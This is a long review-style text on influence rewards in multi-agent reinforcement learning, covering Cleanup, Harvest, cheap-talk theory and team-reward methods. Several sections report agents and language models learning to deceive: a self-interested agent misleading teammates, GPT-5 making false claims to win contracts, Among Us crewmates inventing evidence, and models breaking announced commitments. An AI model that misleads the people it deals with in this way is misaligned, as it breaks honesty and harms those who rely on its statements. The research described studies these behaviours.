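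Equality matters for a different reason in Cleanup, where someone has to do the cleaning. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) tested people in this game. Groups that contributed more earned more, but within a group, those who contributed more than average collected fewer apples than the others. A high total therefore doesn't show that a group divided the work equally.

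Jaques and colleagues also rewarded each agent with its own points plus a fraction of all the other agents' points. A fraction of 0.85 worked best. Collective returns rose in both games, but individual returns were very unequal. In every Cleanup solution that scored more than 20 points in total, at least one agent scored zero or less.

### A test box with no harmful option

Cleanup and Harvest are too complicated to show directly which actions give an agent influence, so Jaques and colleagues built a simpler game called Box Trapped. One agent is shut in a box. The other can open the box with a special action or eat the apples outside, which never run out.

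An agent without the influence reward learned to eat apples and opened the box in 0% of trajectories. With the influence reward, it opened the box in 88%, usually within the first few steps, which left the freed agent plenty of time to eat. Jaques and colleagues plotted one example in which the agent opened the box at the second step and its influence reward spiked then. The reward therefore worked as intended by making the agent take an action that strongly affected its partner.

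In this game, however, an action with a strong effect is also helpful. The agent outside can harm the trapped agent only by leaving it there. Helping also has little downside, because opening the box takes a moment and the freed agent does not reduce the supply of apples.

A more demanding test would start with both agents outside the box and let one shut the other in. A trapped agent behaves differently from a free one, so shutting the box could also earn a high influence reward. If the same agent could both open and shut the box, the influence reward alone would give it no reason to prefer a free partner. The reward might even favour repeated opening and shutting, since that would keep changing the partner's behaviour.

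Jaques and colleagues warn that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way". They add that whether the influence reward leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on the balance between environmental and influence reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also notes that, as defined, the reward encourages influence whether or not it benefits the influencer or its targets.

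Agents in Cleanup and Harvest can influence others in harmful ways, most obviously with the fining beam, which deducts 50 points from the target. The collective returns include those losses and still rose, so the agents either rarely used the beam or gained enough elsewhere to make up for it. A count of fines would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Jaques and colleagues don't give one.

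### Attempts to repeat the result

The original experiments used A3C, a learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the agent expected. Later researchers mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

In the master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) tried PPO in both games and compared agents with and without a combination of additional rewards for curiosity and empowerment. The comparison is relevant to the result of Jaques and colleagues, who had described social influence as a social form of empowerment. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that the additional rewards made a difference, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest.

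Heemskerk did not tune the settings, and states that the findings apply only to untuned settings. They are therefore limited evidence about the influence reward, because comparing two reward schemes can't show which is better if agents fail to learn the game. But the thesis suggests that the benefit is not robust enough to appear with default settings and a different algorithm.

The public code has not settled the matter. Jaques and the researcher Eugene Vinitsky worked on an open-source version of both games, which Heemskerk later developed further. The programmer timf34 keeps a copy, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, with an option for training agents that model one another. Its documented results come from PPO without tuning, and A3C "remains untested".

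Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) did tune each method in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*. They trained groups of five agents with PPO and rewarded every agent for influencing the agents it could see. They also included a curiosity reward, which agents earn when the next observation differs from what they predicted. This comes close to the missing control, because it is an extra reward not explicitly tied to influencing others.

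In Cleanup, agents rewarded for influence did about as well as agents rewarded for curiosity, and both did marginally better than agents with neither reward. In Harvest, most of the methods did not differ substantially. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having an additional reason to explore rather than from influence itself.

However, Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for only one million steps, or 500 episodes of their Cleanup. In the work of Jaques and colleagues, the curriculum alone lasted at least 40 million steps for agents with models. In Harvest, Xiang and colleagues' influence agents performed best after 966,000 steps, near the end of training, so they may still have been improving. The experiment is therefore good evidence that influence gives no quick advantage over curiosity, but weak evidence about what long training would produce.

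The most successful agents in their Cleanup experiment could see one another's rewards, and each had a preferred balance between its own reward and the average of the others. A group with varied preferences did best by a large margin, with three agents mainly cleaning and two mainly eating. The curious agents divided the work in the same proportion but were less specialised and worse at their roles, so a division of labour was not enough by itself.

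### Rewarding only useful influence

Later methods keep the influence score but make it depend on some measure of benefit. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines several terms in one reward, including the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues and a term that multiplies an agent's influence on a partner by the reward the partner receives.

In the corridor, multiplying influence by the partner's expected reward distinguishes stepping aside from blocking. Both acts score 0.37 for influence, but the partner's expected reward is 0.9 after the first and 0 after the second, so stepping aside earns about 0.33 and blocking earns nothing. The version weighted by the partner's reward also did best in Kölle and colleagues' experiments.

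They tested it only in a game called Consume/Explore, with four agents and three random seeds, so it isn't clear how well it would work in Harvest, where helping a partner can hurt the group. An agent that leads its neighbour to the last apple in a patch would earn the full reward for that influence, even though no more apples would grow there. Weighting by the partner's reward also gives up the main practical advantage of the original, because agents again need to know what others earn.

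Yu and colleagues instead let the team's advantage determine how much influence counts. Their method did better than the original influence reward in three games with simple moving particles. Their measure relies on a shared team reward, which agents in Cleanup and Harvest don't have. Adding up all the agents' rewards would supply one, but then the agents could also learn from the sum directly.

Recent tests show how well that simpler approach can work. Guo and colleagues trained agents in their faster version of Cleanup with different degrees of reward sharing:

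| Value of another agent's point, relative to one's own | Collective return in Cleanup | Collective return in Harvest, open map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

In Cleanup, agents did best when others' rewards counted half as much as their own. Guo and colleagues suggest that full sharing makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions earned the reward, and lets the agent benefit from others' work without contributing. Results at this weighting varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 340. On the open Harvest map, returns kept rising up to full sharing. The best way to reward agents therefore differed between the two games, as it did with influence.

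These returns cannot be compared with those of Jaques and colleagues, because the maps and rules differ. Guo and colleagues tested six algorithms and variants, including PPO with individual and shared rewards, but none with an influence reward. Nobody has compared an influence reward with these newer baselines in the same version of Cleanup or Harvest over a long training period.

Both games are also difficult for language models. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested them in open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where each agent sees only its own reward. In Cleanup, agents often credited their apples to their own harvesting and overlooked the cleaning that had made the apples grow. They then kept leaving the cleaning to others in later trials. Some of the leading models did fairly well, but none fully solved either dilemma.

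## Messages that inform and messages that mislead

Agents can ignore a message, unlike a blocked corridor or a fine. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages therefore can't be uncooperative. A listener that learns only from its own apples and fines has no reason to act on a message that doesn't help it, so a speaker can gain influence only by sending useful information.

### A second output for messages

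To test this, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent's neural network in Cleanup and Harvest two outputs, or heads. One head chose the agent's action, and the other a symbol that all the other agents received one step later. The symbols had no meaning at first. The action head learned only from environmental reward, while the message head also received the influence reward for changing what others did next. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message head no environmental reward.

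For most of training, groups with the influence reward earned more than groups with the same channel but no influence reward. They also scored higher on speaker consistency, which Jaques and colleagues measured from 0 to 1. The score is high if, for example, an agent always sends the same symbol when it cleans the river. In the groups without the influence reward, the symbols had almost no relationship to what listeners did next.

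Even with the reward, listeners rarely responded. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. In those steps, the speaker's symbol and the listener's next action had high mutual information, which suggests that listeners reacted to relevant messages and ignored the rest.

Jaques and colleagues also sampled 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, and found that agents influenced more often tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They take this as evidence that the messages contained useful information. However, settings that help agents learn could raise both their responsiveness and their reward. Cutting off one listener's messages in an otherwise identical group would have been a more direct test.

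### How much a useful speaker can lie

Even a listener that learns perfectly may keep following a speaker that often sends false messages. In an invented example, a listener can't see a field that has apples 20% of the time. It loses 1 point by walking there and earns 4 if it finds apples. Without messages, the listener stays where it is, because a trip earns only 0.8 points on average, less than the point it loses by walking.

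A speaker that can see the field has a symbol for "apples". If it is honest, the listener makes a trip 20% of the time and gains 3 points from each, an average of 0.6 points per opportunity. If the speaker also sends the symbol half the time when the field is empty, two out of three trips are wasted. The listener should still go when it receives the symbol, because a one-in-three chance of 4 points is worth more than the 1 point it gives up to make the trip. It gains an average of 0.2 points per opportunity, less than with an honest speaker but more than with no speaker. The listener does better by ignoring the speaker only if the speaker lies about more than three-quarters of empty fields.

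These lies can even increase the influence reward. If the listener follows every call, the mutual information between message and action depends only on how often the speaker calls. It is 0.50 nats for the honest speaker, which calls 20% of the time, and 0.67 nats for the one that lies about half the empty fields and so calls 60% of the time.

Jaques and colleagues argue that an unreliable speaker would lose influence over repeated interactions, though perhaps not in a single encounter. In this example, the speaker loses influence only after lying a great deal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that game theorists call the speaker's strategy Bayesian persuasion if the speaker commits in advance to what it will reveal. Because the listener can ignore messages, once it has learned, it does at least as well as it would without them, though the messages may still be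 false.

### A self-interested agent in a cooperative team

Misleading messages emerged in experiments from 2020. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team and then replaced one member with an agent that optimized only its own reward.

Each agent's network turns the agent's observations into a list of numbers and sends the list to agents within range. Those agents combine the lists they receive and pass the result on, so information can travel through several agents. The last part of the network turns the combined information into action probabilities. This design, called a graph neural network, lets researchers calculate how a small change in one agent's message would change another agent's action.

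Training had three stages:

1. The whole team learned to maximise the sum of its members' rewards.
2. A self-interested agent replaced one member and learned while the others' policies stayed fixed.
3. The other agents resumed training in its presence.

In the second stage, the self-interested agent $n$ adjusted its parameters $\theta^n$ in the direction

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \ln \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\Big].$$

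Here $z$ is what all the agents observe, and $A^n$ is how much better agent $n$ did than expected. The sum includes the other agents' actions, which depend on $n$'s messages. Messages that led others to act to $n$'s benefit therefore became more likely, whether or not they were true.

Blumenkamp and Prorok used three grid tasks. In the coverage task, six agents earned reward for entering cells that nobody had visited. A split version rewarded this in only one half of the map. In path planning, 16 agents each earned reward for every step spent at their own goal, and no two could occupy the same cell. The table shows average returns per agent, with the group's total in the last column.

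| Task | Situation | Each cooperative agent | Self-interested agent | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cooperative team only | 67.1 | – | 403 |
| | Self-interested agent, no messages from it | 58.6 | 45.5 | 339 |
| | Self-interested agent, with messages | 45.6 | 103.7 | 332 |
| | After the others retrain | 60.8 | 32.9 | 337 |
| Split coverage | Cooperative team only | 52.9 | – | 317 |
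| | Self-interested agent, no messages from it | 47.5 | 27.6 | 265 |
| | Self-interested agent, with messages | 34.8 | 90.9 | 265 |
| | After the others retrain | 50.8 | 10.4 | 264 |
| Path planning | Cooperative team only | 29.1 | – | 466 |
| | Self-interested agent, no messages from it | 28.0 | 17.8 | 438 |
| | Self-interested agent, with messages | 8.9 | 37.7 | 171 |
| | After the others retrain | 27.1 | 5.6 | 412 |

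Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. In the two coverage tasks, the messages mainly moved reward from the team to the self-interested agent. The group's total hardly changed, because that agent could visit the cells that the others missed. In path planning, the messages cut the group's total by 61%, because when an agent fails to reach its goal, no other agent can collect the lost reward.

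To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. In the coverage task, the reconstruction scored 0.82 out of 1 for cooperative agents and 0.29 for the self-interested one. A low score alone could mean that the agent had switched to an unfamiliar code, but the self-interested agent's messages also misled the other agents about which cells were already covered. These messages fit the definition of deception that Chelărescu (2021) adopts in *Deception in Social Learning*: false communication that tends to benefit the communicator.

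The self-interested agent was not rewarded for harming others. When Blumenkamp and Prorok physically separated the agents so that they didn't compete for the same cells, the messages made no difference to performance. Competition had a similar effect in a 2007 experiment described in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), where teams of robots competing for food developed signals that misled their rivals.

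### Why the two experiments disagree

Jaques and colleagues let their listeners keep learning alongside the speakers. Blumenkamp and Prorok let theirs learn to rely on honest teammates, then held the listeners' policies fixed while one speaker changed. The game's rules did not force these listeners to act on that speaker's messages, but with fixed policies they could not learn to ignore them.

Once the other agents could learn again, they recovered most of what they had lost. The self-interested agent ended with a lower average return than when it had sent no messages, although its results in path planning varied widely. This supports the argument that listeners can protect themselves. However, Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the self-interested agent could have learned new ways to mislead them.

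Repeated interaction can help listeners discover that a speaker is unreliable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation and a reliable history among the things that can make messages credible. But learning from experience can also make an agent vulnerable. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* introduces a way to train an adversary to gain control over a learning agent using only messages.

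The experiments also differ in how much the agents' interests overlap. In Cleanup, a speaker that keeps a cleaner from walking to an empty field can benefit too, because the cleaner goes on making apples grow. In the coverage tasks, any cell one agent visits is no longer available to the others, so a self-interested agent gains by sending them elsewhere.

### Cheap talk

Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be verified, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such messages can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests differ. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) uses a version of Crawford and Sobel's model.

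A speaker sees a number $x$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener chooses a number $y$ and loses $(y - x)^2$. The speaker loses $(y - x - b)^2$, so it wants $y$ to be higher than $x$ by $b$, its bias. If the listener took each report as the exact value of $x$, the speaker would exaggerate by $b$. Exact honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour.

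Vaguer messages can still work. Suppose the speaker reports only whether $x$ is below or above a cutoff $c$. The listener's best response is the middle of the reported range, $c/2$ or $(1 + c)/2$. At the cutoff, the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred choice, $c + b$, must lie halfway between these responses:

$$c + b = \frac{1 + 2c}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

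With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the listener chooses 0.15 or 0.65. Its expected loss is 63% lower than it would be with no information. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no cutoff exists and the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Babbling is also an equilibrium when interests agree, so common interest makes communication possible but doesn't guarantee it.

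In all these equilibria, the listener does at least as well as it would by ignoring the speaker, which agrees with Jaques and colleagues' argument. The theory doesn't apply to listeners that haven't adapted yet, like those in Blumenkamp and Prorok's second stage.

How fast listeners adapt also affects what agents learn. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let both sides learn by reinforcement. The agents reached equilibrium play, and their messages became less informative as the bias grew. Calvano and colleagues instead paired a learning speaker with a listener that always gave the best response to the speaker's current policy. With a bias, the speaker kept exaggerating and the listener kept correcting for it, so the meanings of the messages never settled. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium. Calvano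 and colleagues suspect that a listener slower than the speaker would fare worse, and that communication might even collapse into babbling.

Agents can also use messages successfully without agreeing on what the messages mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to coordinate through signals. In about 40% of experiments, the listener never responded as the sender intended, yet the pair still earned high rewards. A high reward for the listener is therefore weak evidence that it understood the sender.

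### Deception among language models

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied language models that adapted their messages to a listener that didn't adapt. The models competed for a contract by describing their abilities to a client, played by GPT-4o, that couldn't check their claims. Each competitor revised its written strategy once, after seeing how a session had gone. When GPT-5 was given no instruction about deception, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deceptive claims rose from 64% to 78%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract when the instructions favoured honesty, though its bids still contained false claims.

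Listeners did adapt in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which used a version of the game Among Us where four crewmates try to identify one imposter. The crewmates learned to predict the imposter from what they saw and heard. They were also rewarded for each message they sent, by the amount it changed the living crewmates' total confidence in the right answer. A message that raised two crewmates' confidence from 0.3 to 0.5 each and left the others' unchanged earned 0.4. Unlike the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, this reward is negative when a message misleads.

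Together, these methods doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, though most of the gain came from learning to listen. Sarkar and colleagues then trained imposters on the reverse of the speaking reward. The imposters learned to accuse others, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them. But when the two sides took turns training, the crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games.

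Even messages that led to the right answer weren't always true. Crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real imposter, because the reward depended on what listeners concluded, not on whether the evidence was real. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes protected themselves by staying silent and voting out whoever spoke. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention.

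*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated play led only some models to keep their word more often. In each of 10 rounds, groups of five agents announced what they would do, acted, and saw the results. In a game where diners split a restaurant bill and each chose a cheap or an expensive meal, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, while GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% throughout. In groups that mixed different models, some treated announcements as commitments and others didn't, which led to differences in payoff that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

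Broken announcements didn't always hurt the group. Llama 4 Maverick usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. It broke 98.4% of its announcements, but its groups earned an average of 2.99 points per agent, compared with 2.00 for GPT-5.2's groups, which ordered expensive meals. The share of statements that are false therefore doesn't measure harm. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports shares of this kind. It found that 44% of agents' stated intentions in a sustainability game were dishonest even without permission to lie. Permission raised this to 65%, and letting agents remember their neighbours made little difference.

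Whether listeners can keep up with speakers depends partly on whether reading others is easier to learn than influencing them. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that training improved models' ability to read others more reliably than their ability to influence them. In the hidden-role game Avalon, training raised one small model's accuracy at working out who was on which team from about 55% to 78% (the model was Qwen2.5-7B). Gains in steering votes depended more on the exact reward and setting. This difference would favour listeners if it also held when speakers and listeners learn together, but in the experiments across different games, Zhang and colleagues trained one player at a time against opponents that didn't learn.

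## Influence in teams that share one reward

Even when agents share one reward, so that none can gain by harming another, influence can lower that reward. Teammates interfere with one another, and an agent that earns extra reward for influence may earn it in ways that don't help the team. Researchers still use these extra rewards because some teams never find a joint solution without them.

### Holding a door open

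Wang and colleagues designed a game called Pass to show the problem. Two agents start in the left half of a 30 by 30 maze, and a door leads to the right half. The door is open only while an agent stands on one of two switches, one in each half. One agent must stand on the left switch while its partner goes through, and the partner must then stand on the right switch so the first agent can follow. The team earns 1,000 points if both agents reach the right half within 300 steps, and nothing otherwise.

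Agents that move at random almost never earn those points. For a rough estimate, suppose each half has 450 cells and the agents wander evenly over them. One agent is on the switch while the other is at the door on about 1 step in 100,000, or once in about 340 episodes. The second crossing needs another such coincidence, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,350 if 150 steps are left. The team would therefore succeed about once in 450,000 episodes. Until then, an agent cannot learn from the reward that standing on a switch is useful.

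A common remedy is a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Wang and colleagues used a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so the hundredth visit to a cell earns a tenth as much as the first. This bonus encourages each agent to explore the maze but gives it little reason to stay on a switch, because every further step there is a repeat visit.

They therefore also rewarded each agent for influencing where its partner goes. Their first method uses the information measure for physical influence, which is high when an agent causes an outcome that is otherwise unlikely for its partner. Suppose the door is open on 1% of the partner's attempts to go through. The agent on the switch receives a reward of $\ln(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$ when an attempt succeeds, but only 0.01 when the partner walks into a closed door.

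The same measure favoured blocking in the corridor, where blocked moves were rare, but in Pass it favours helping, at least at first, because an open door is rare. Once the door is usually open, the influence reward would favour keeping it shut. By then the team is regularly earning 1,000 points for getting both agents through, which should outweigh the difference in influence reward.

The second method, based on the value of interaction, multiplies a similar comparison of probabilities by the return the partner can expect from its new position, and adds the partner's curiosity bonus.

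Teams trained with either influence reward learned Pass much faster than teams trained with the other methods that solved it. The information-based reward singled out the switches and the door within 100 training updates. The value-based reward took up to 2,100 updates because it also depends on learned estimates of what the partner's positions are worth. When Wang and colleagues instead added the partner's whole expected return to an agent's reward, without isolating the agent's contribution, the signal was noisy and the team did not learn the task.

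Curiosity alone could undo what a team had learned. With one well-known curiosity method, which treated the two agents as a single learner, the agents seemed to have found a way through the door after 4,671 updates. Within six more updates, both had drifted to the walls. Wang and colleagues suspect that the middle of the room had become so familiar to the agents that the walls were more interesting.

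### Doors that lead nowhere

Agents can also influence each other in ways that don't help them earn the reward. In Secret-Room, the left switch opens three doors at once, and each of the three rooms behind them has a switch for its own door. Only one room holds the reward. One agent can affect the other through six switch-door pairs, but four of these are useless because they involve doors to the other two rooms.

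After 7,400 updates, the information-based reward was still about the same for all three doors. The value-based reward was noisy at first, because an unfamiliar room earns a curiosity bonus even if it is empty. The value of sending a partner into an empty room fell as the bonuses faded, and the two useful pairs stood out. Teams with the value-based reward did better in this game. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information-based reward works better when every interaction leads towards the team's reward, and that the value-based reward works better when some interactions do not.

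In Push-Box, two agents have to push a box to a wall, and the box moves only if both push in the same direction at once. An agent that pushes alone stays where it is, so when a second agent joins in, it changes its partner's position as well as the box's. Both influence rewards measure this effect. Teams trained with these rewards were far more successful than the rest, which struggled to earn any reward.

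Their Island game has a poor solution that is easy to find. Two agents can collect nine treasures worth 10 points each, which is fastest if they spread out. They can also kill a beast worth 300 points, but an agent that fights it alone dies before killing it. Once the agents have learned to spread out, one that approaches the beast will usually face it alone. The influence rewards helped because the beast's damage is split among the agents in range. An agent that stands beside its partner halves the damage the partner takes, which counts as influence, so the agents had a reason to be near the beast together.

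### Coordinating on a poor habit

An influence reward can also strengthen a poor solution. Suppose two agents each choose one of four meeting places. The team earns 10 points if they meet at either of two good places, 4 if they meet at either of two poor ones, and nothing if they miss each other. If the agents always meet but alternate evenly between the poor places, the mutual information between their choices is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. It is the same if they alternate evenly between the good places, so a reward for mutual information is equal in both cases. If one agent leaves the poor places to try a good one alone, the team loses 4 points, and the agent also loses influence reward because the link between the two agents' choices weakens.

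*PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by raising mutual information for good joint behaviour and lowering it for bad during training. In the example, lowering it for the poor habit would loosen the link between the agents' choices. If they ended up choosing independently and evenly among the four points, they would meet at a good one an eighth of the time, whereas under the old habit they never did. Training could then strengthen the link at the good points. This requires the team to find better behaviour at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no sign that the old habit is poor.

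### Training agents to respond

Agents that train together can also learn to rely on what a partner usually does instead of watching what it is doing. To prevent this, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (*Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment*, 2022) added transfer empowerment to the shared reward. Transfer empowerment measures how much one agent could influence another.

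The test pairs a speaker that knows which landmark is the target with a listener that has to go there. The speaker sends one symbol per step. The simple task has three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so one symbol per landmark is enough. The challenging task has six landmarks without colours and only five symbols, so the speaker does better by signalling directions to the listener. The hard task adds six obstacles and hides the landmarks from the listener. The table gives the listener's average distance from the target and, for the hard task, how often it hit obstacles.

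| Training reward | Simple, distance | Challenging, distance | Hard, distance | Hard, obstacle hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward only | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| With transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |
| With the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |

Transfer empowerment nearly doubled the distance in the simple task. In the hard task, it cut the distance by 15% and more than halved obstacle hits. Steering works only if the listener reacts to each symbol. When the researchers held the symbol fixed, listeners trained with transfer empowerment moved in a clearly different direction for each symbol, and one symbol made them stop. Listeners trained on the team reward alone never chose to stand still.

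The harm in the simple task may depend on how long the agents train. In their 2020 experiments, van der Heiden and colleagues trained agents for 25,000 episodes instead of 10,000. The listener then reached the target in 91.1% of episodes with transfer empowerment and 92.0% without it. When there were obstacles and more landmarks than symbols, it did so in 61.1% of episodes with transfer empowerment and 40.5% without it.

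The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues did worst on distance in all three of the 2022 tasks. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that it interferes with good strategies, because actual mutual information is high only if agents keep varying what they do. However, their baseline learned with access to every agent's observations, whereas they describe the influence method as decentralised. The 2020 experiments allow a fairer comparison because they include a decentralised baseline. Compared with that baseline, the influence reward raised the listener's success in the simple task from 32.0% to 88.0%. But in a navigation task where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, it lowered success from 69.3% to 61.9% and raised the collision rate from 50.0% to 70.3%.

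In the navigation task, teammates can interfere with one another by colliding, which costs the whole team points. Another measure, joint empowerment, worked best there. It measures how much all the agents' actions together can determine the next state, and it is low when agents are too close together to manoeuvre. Compared with the centralised baseline, it cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3% and raised the success rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. Transfer empowerment cut the collision rate only to 43.3% and raised the success rate to 89.9%. Joint empowerment also avoids a separate calculation for each pair of agents.

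### Spreading influence too thinly

Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of Push-Box with two boxes. The team earns 100 points if either box reaches a wall in time and loses 1 point otherwise. A box moves one cell when one agent pushes it and two when both do. One agent alone is too slow, so both have to pick the same box and keep pushing it.

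The state consists of eight numbers: the horizontal and vertical positions of both agents and both boxes. For each number $d$, the method measures how much more it changed than it would have if one agent had acted at random:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_t^d = \sum_i \Big( \big|\hat s_{t+1}^d(a_t) - s_t^d\big| - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a^i}\big[\,\big|\hat s_{t+1}^d(\tilde a^i, a_t^{-i}) - s_t^d\big|\,\big] \Big).$$

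Here $\hat s$ is the next state that a learned model predicts. A running total, $e_t^d = \gamma e_{t-1}^d + \mathrm{Inf}_t^d$, records how much the team has recently influenced each number. The extra reward is

$$r_t = \sum_d w_d \, \mathrm{Inf}_t^d \, \max(e_{t-1}^d, 1),$$

where the weights $w_d$ are larger for numbers whose changes vary little under the current policies.

Suppose both agents push a box to the right and it moves two cells. If one of them had chosen at random among the eight directions, the box would have moved two cells one time in eight and one cell otherwise, an average of 1.125. Each agent contributes 0.875, so their influence is 1.75. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the running total after ten such pushes is about 16.7. Ignoring the weights, the eleventh push earns about 29 points, while a first push on the other box would earn 1.75, so the running total rewards agents for staying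 with one box.

Without the weights, however, agents can earn influence reward more easily by moving themselves than by moving boxes. An agent that always moves diagonally changes both of its coordinates at every step, while a random move changes each coordinate only three times in four, so the agent earns influence reward without touching a box. In the experiment, agents trained without the weights moved the boxes more than agents with no influence reward did. But they spread their influence over all eight numbers, which left too little for the boxes, and they failed the task.

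Only the full method solved the task. Agents trained with the weights but without the running total pushed the boxes without staying with any one of them. Agents trained with an earlier method, which rewards influence only on parts of the state that people select in advance, also failed, even though that method targeted the boxes.

In StarCraft, where teams earned reward only for winning or losing a battle, the parts depended less on each other. On one map, the weights and the running total each improved results alone, and improved them more together. The largest weights went to the enemies' health, which changes substantially only when several agents attack the same enemy. On a harder map, teams trained with the full method won 60% of battles after 5.3 million steps. QMIX, a standard method that combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team, needed 13.1 million steps, even with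 additional rewards during the battle. The gap was smaller on the first map, where the full method needed 3.2 million steps and QMIX needed 4.2 million. In the cooking game Overcooked, the method raised the return by 12%, from 195.7 to 218.5.

In simulated football, the largest weights went to the opposing goalkeeper, who mostly stands still. The agents learned to draw the keeper out of position, and in one recorded episode they scored when the keeper moved. But changing something that rarely changes is not always useful. If the room also contained a heavy crate that gave no reward, the crate could receive as much weight as the boxes. The influence reward has no term for the value of a change, so it could lead agents to the crate, much as the information-based reward in Secret-Room led them to the wrong doors.

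### Interference from opponents

Opponents can keep teammates from helping each other even when the teammates are close together. Cheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, predict this interference and use it to choose which agents work in a group. They calculate the path between two teammates with the lowest total weight, where each step's weight is 1 plus the interference predicted for that cell. Interference is strongest near an enemy and in the direction a small neural network predicts it will attack.

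An agent can join a group only if the path to its leader has a weighted length of 9 or less. For example, a leader six steps away through cells with an interference of 1 is out of reach because the path's weighted length is 12, while a leader eight steps away along a safe route is eligible because that path's weighted length is 8. The agents with the most teammates in reach become leaders, and each of the others joins the smallest group available to it.

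Cheng and colleagues tested this in StarCraft battles on two maps with many obstacles. They trained their team against teams that used seven other methods, for 2 million steps each. Their team won 78% to 88% of battles on one map and 63% to 81% on the other, a maze. They report a win-rate advantage of 4.58 to 31.56 times, but those figures match the ratio of wins to losses, which leaves out the battles that ended in draws.

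They then removed parts of the method and played each version against a method that groups agents by whether they can see each other:

| Version | Path-cost limit | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9 | 83.6% |
| Shorter limit | 3 | 75.5% |
| Shorter limit | 6 | 79.9% |
| Longer limit | 12 | 73.7% |
| No interference prediction | 9 | 74.7% |
| Straight-line distance instead of paths | none | 65.5% |

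Removing interference prediction lowered the win rate by nine points, but part of that drop may come from the path limit. Without the prediction, interference adds nothing to a path's weighted length, so a limit of 9 includes more distant teammates. Raising the limit to 12 in the full method also includes more of them, and it lowered the win rate by about as much. Testing a version with no interference prediction and a lower limit would separate the effect of losing the prediction from the effect of including more distant teammates.

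The benefit also depended on team size. Against the same opponent, the full method won about 56% of battles with three agents per side, 65% with six, 86% with twelve and 79% with eighteen. Three agents can be grouped in only a few ways, and both methods ended up with similar groups. On an open map against the game's built-in opponent, the method came second to CommFormer, which learns the communication links directly but took more than four times as long to train.

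Cheng and colleagues write that their predictions also cover conflicts between teammates, such as crowding, but the algorithm in their appendix builds its interference map only from enemies.

### Three robot arms and one disk

Teammates that handle the same object almost always affect one another. Three robot arms that lift a disk together can tilt or squeeze it if their movements don't match. In *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such arms to lift a disk without communicating. Each arm has access to its own joint angles and the disk's height and tilt, but not to what the other arms are doing.

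Each arm moves three joints, so predicting the other two arms' actions would take six numbers, plus three for each additional arm. Luo and colleagues instead gave each arm a small network meant to summarise the other arms' combined effect on the disk in two numbers, however many arms there are. They tested this approach only with three arms.

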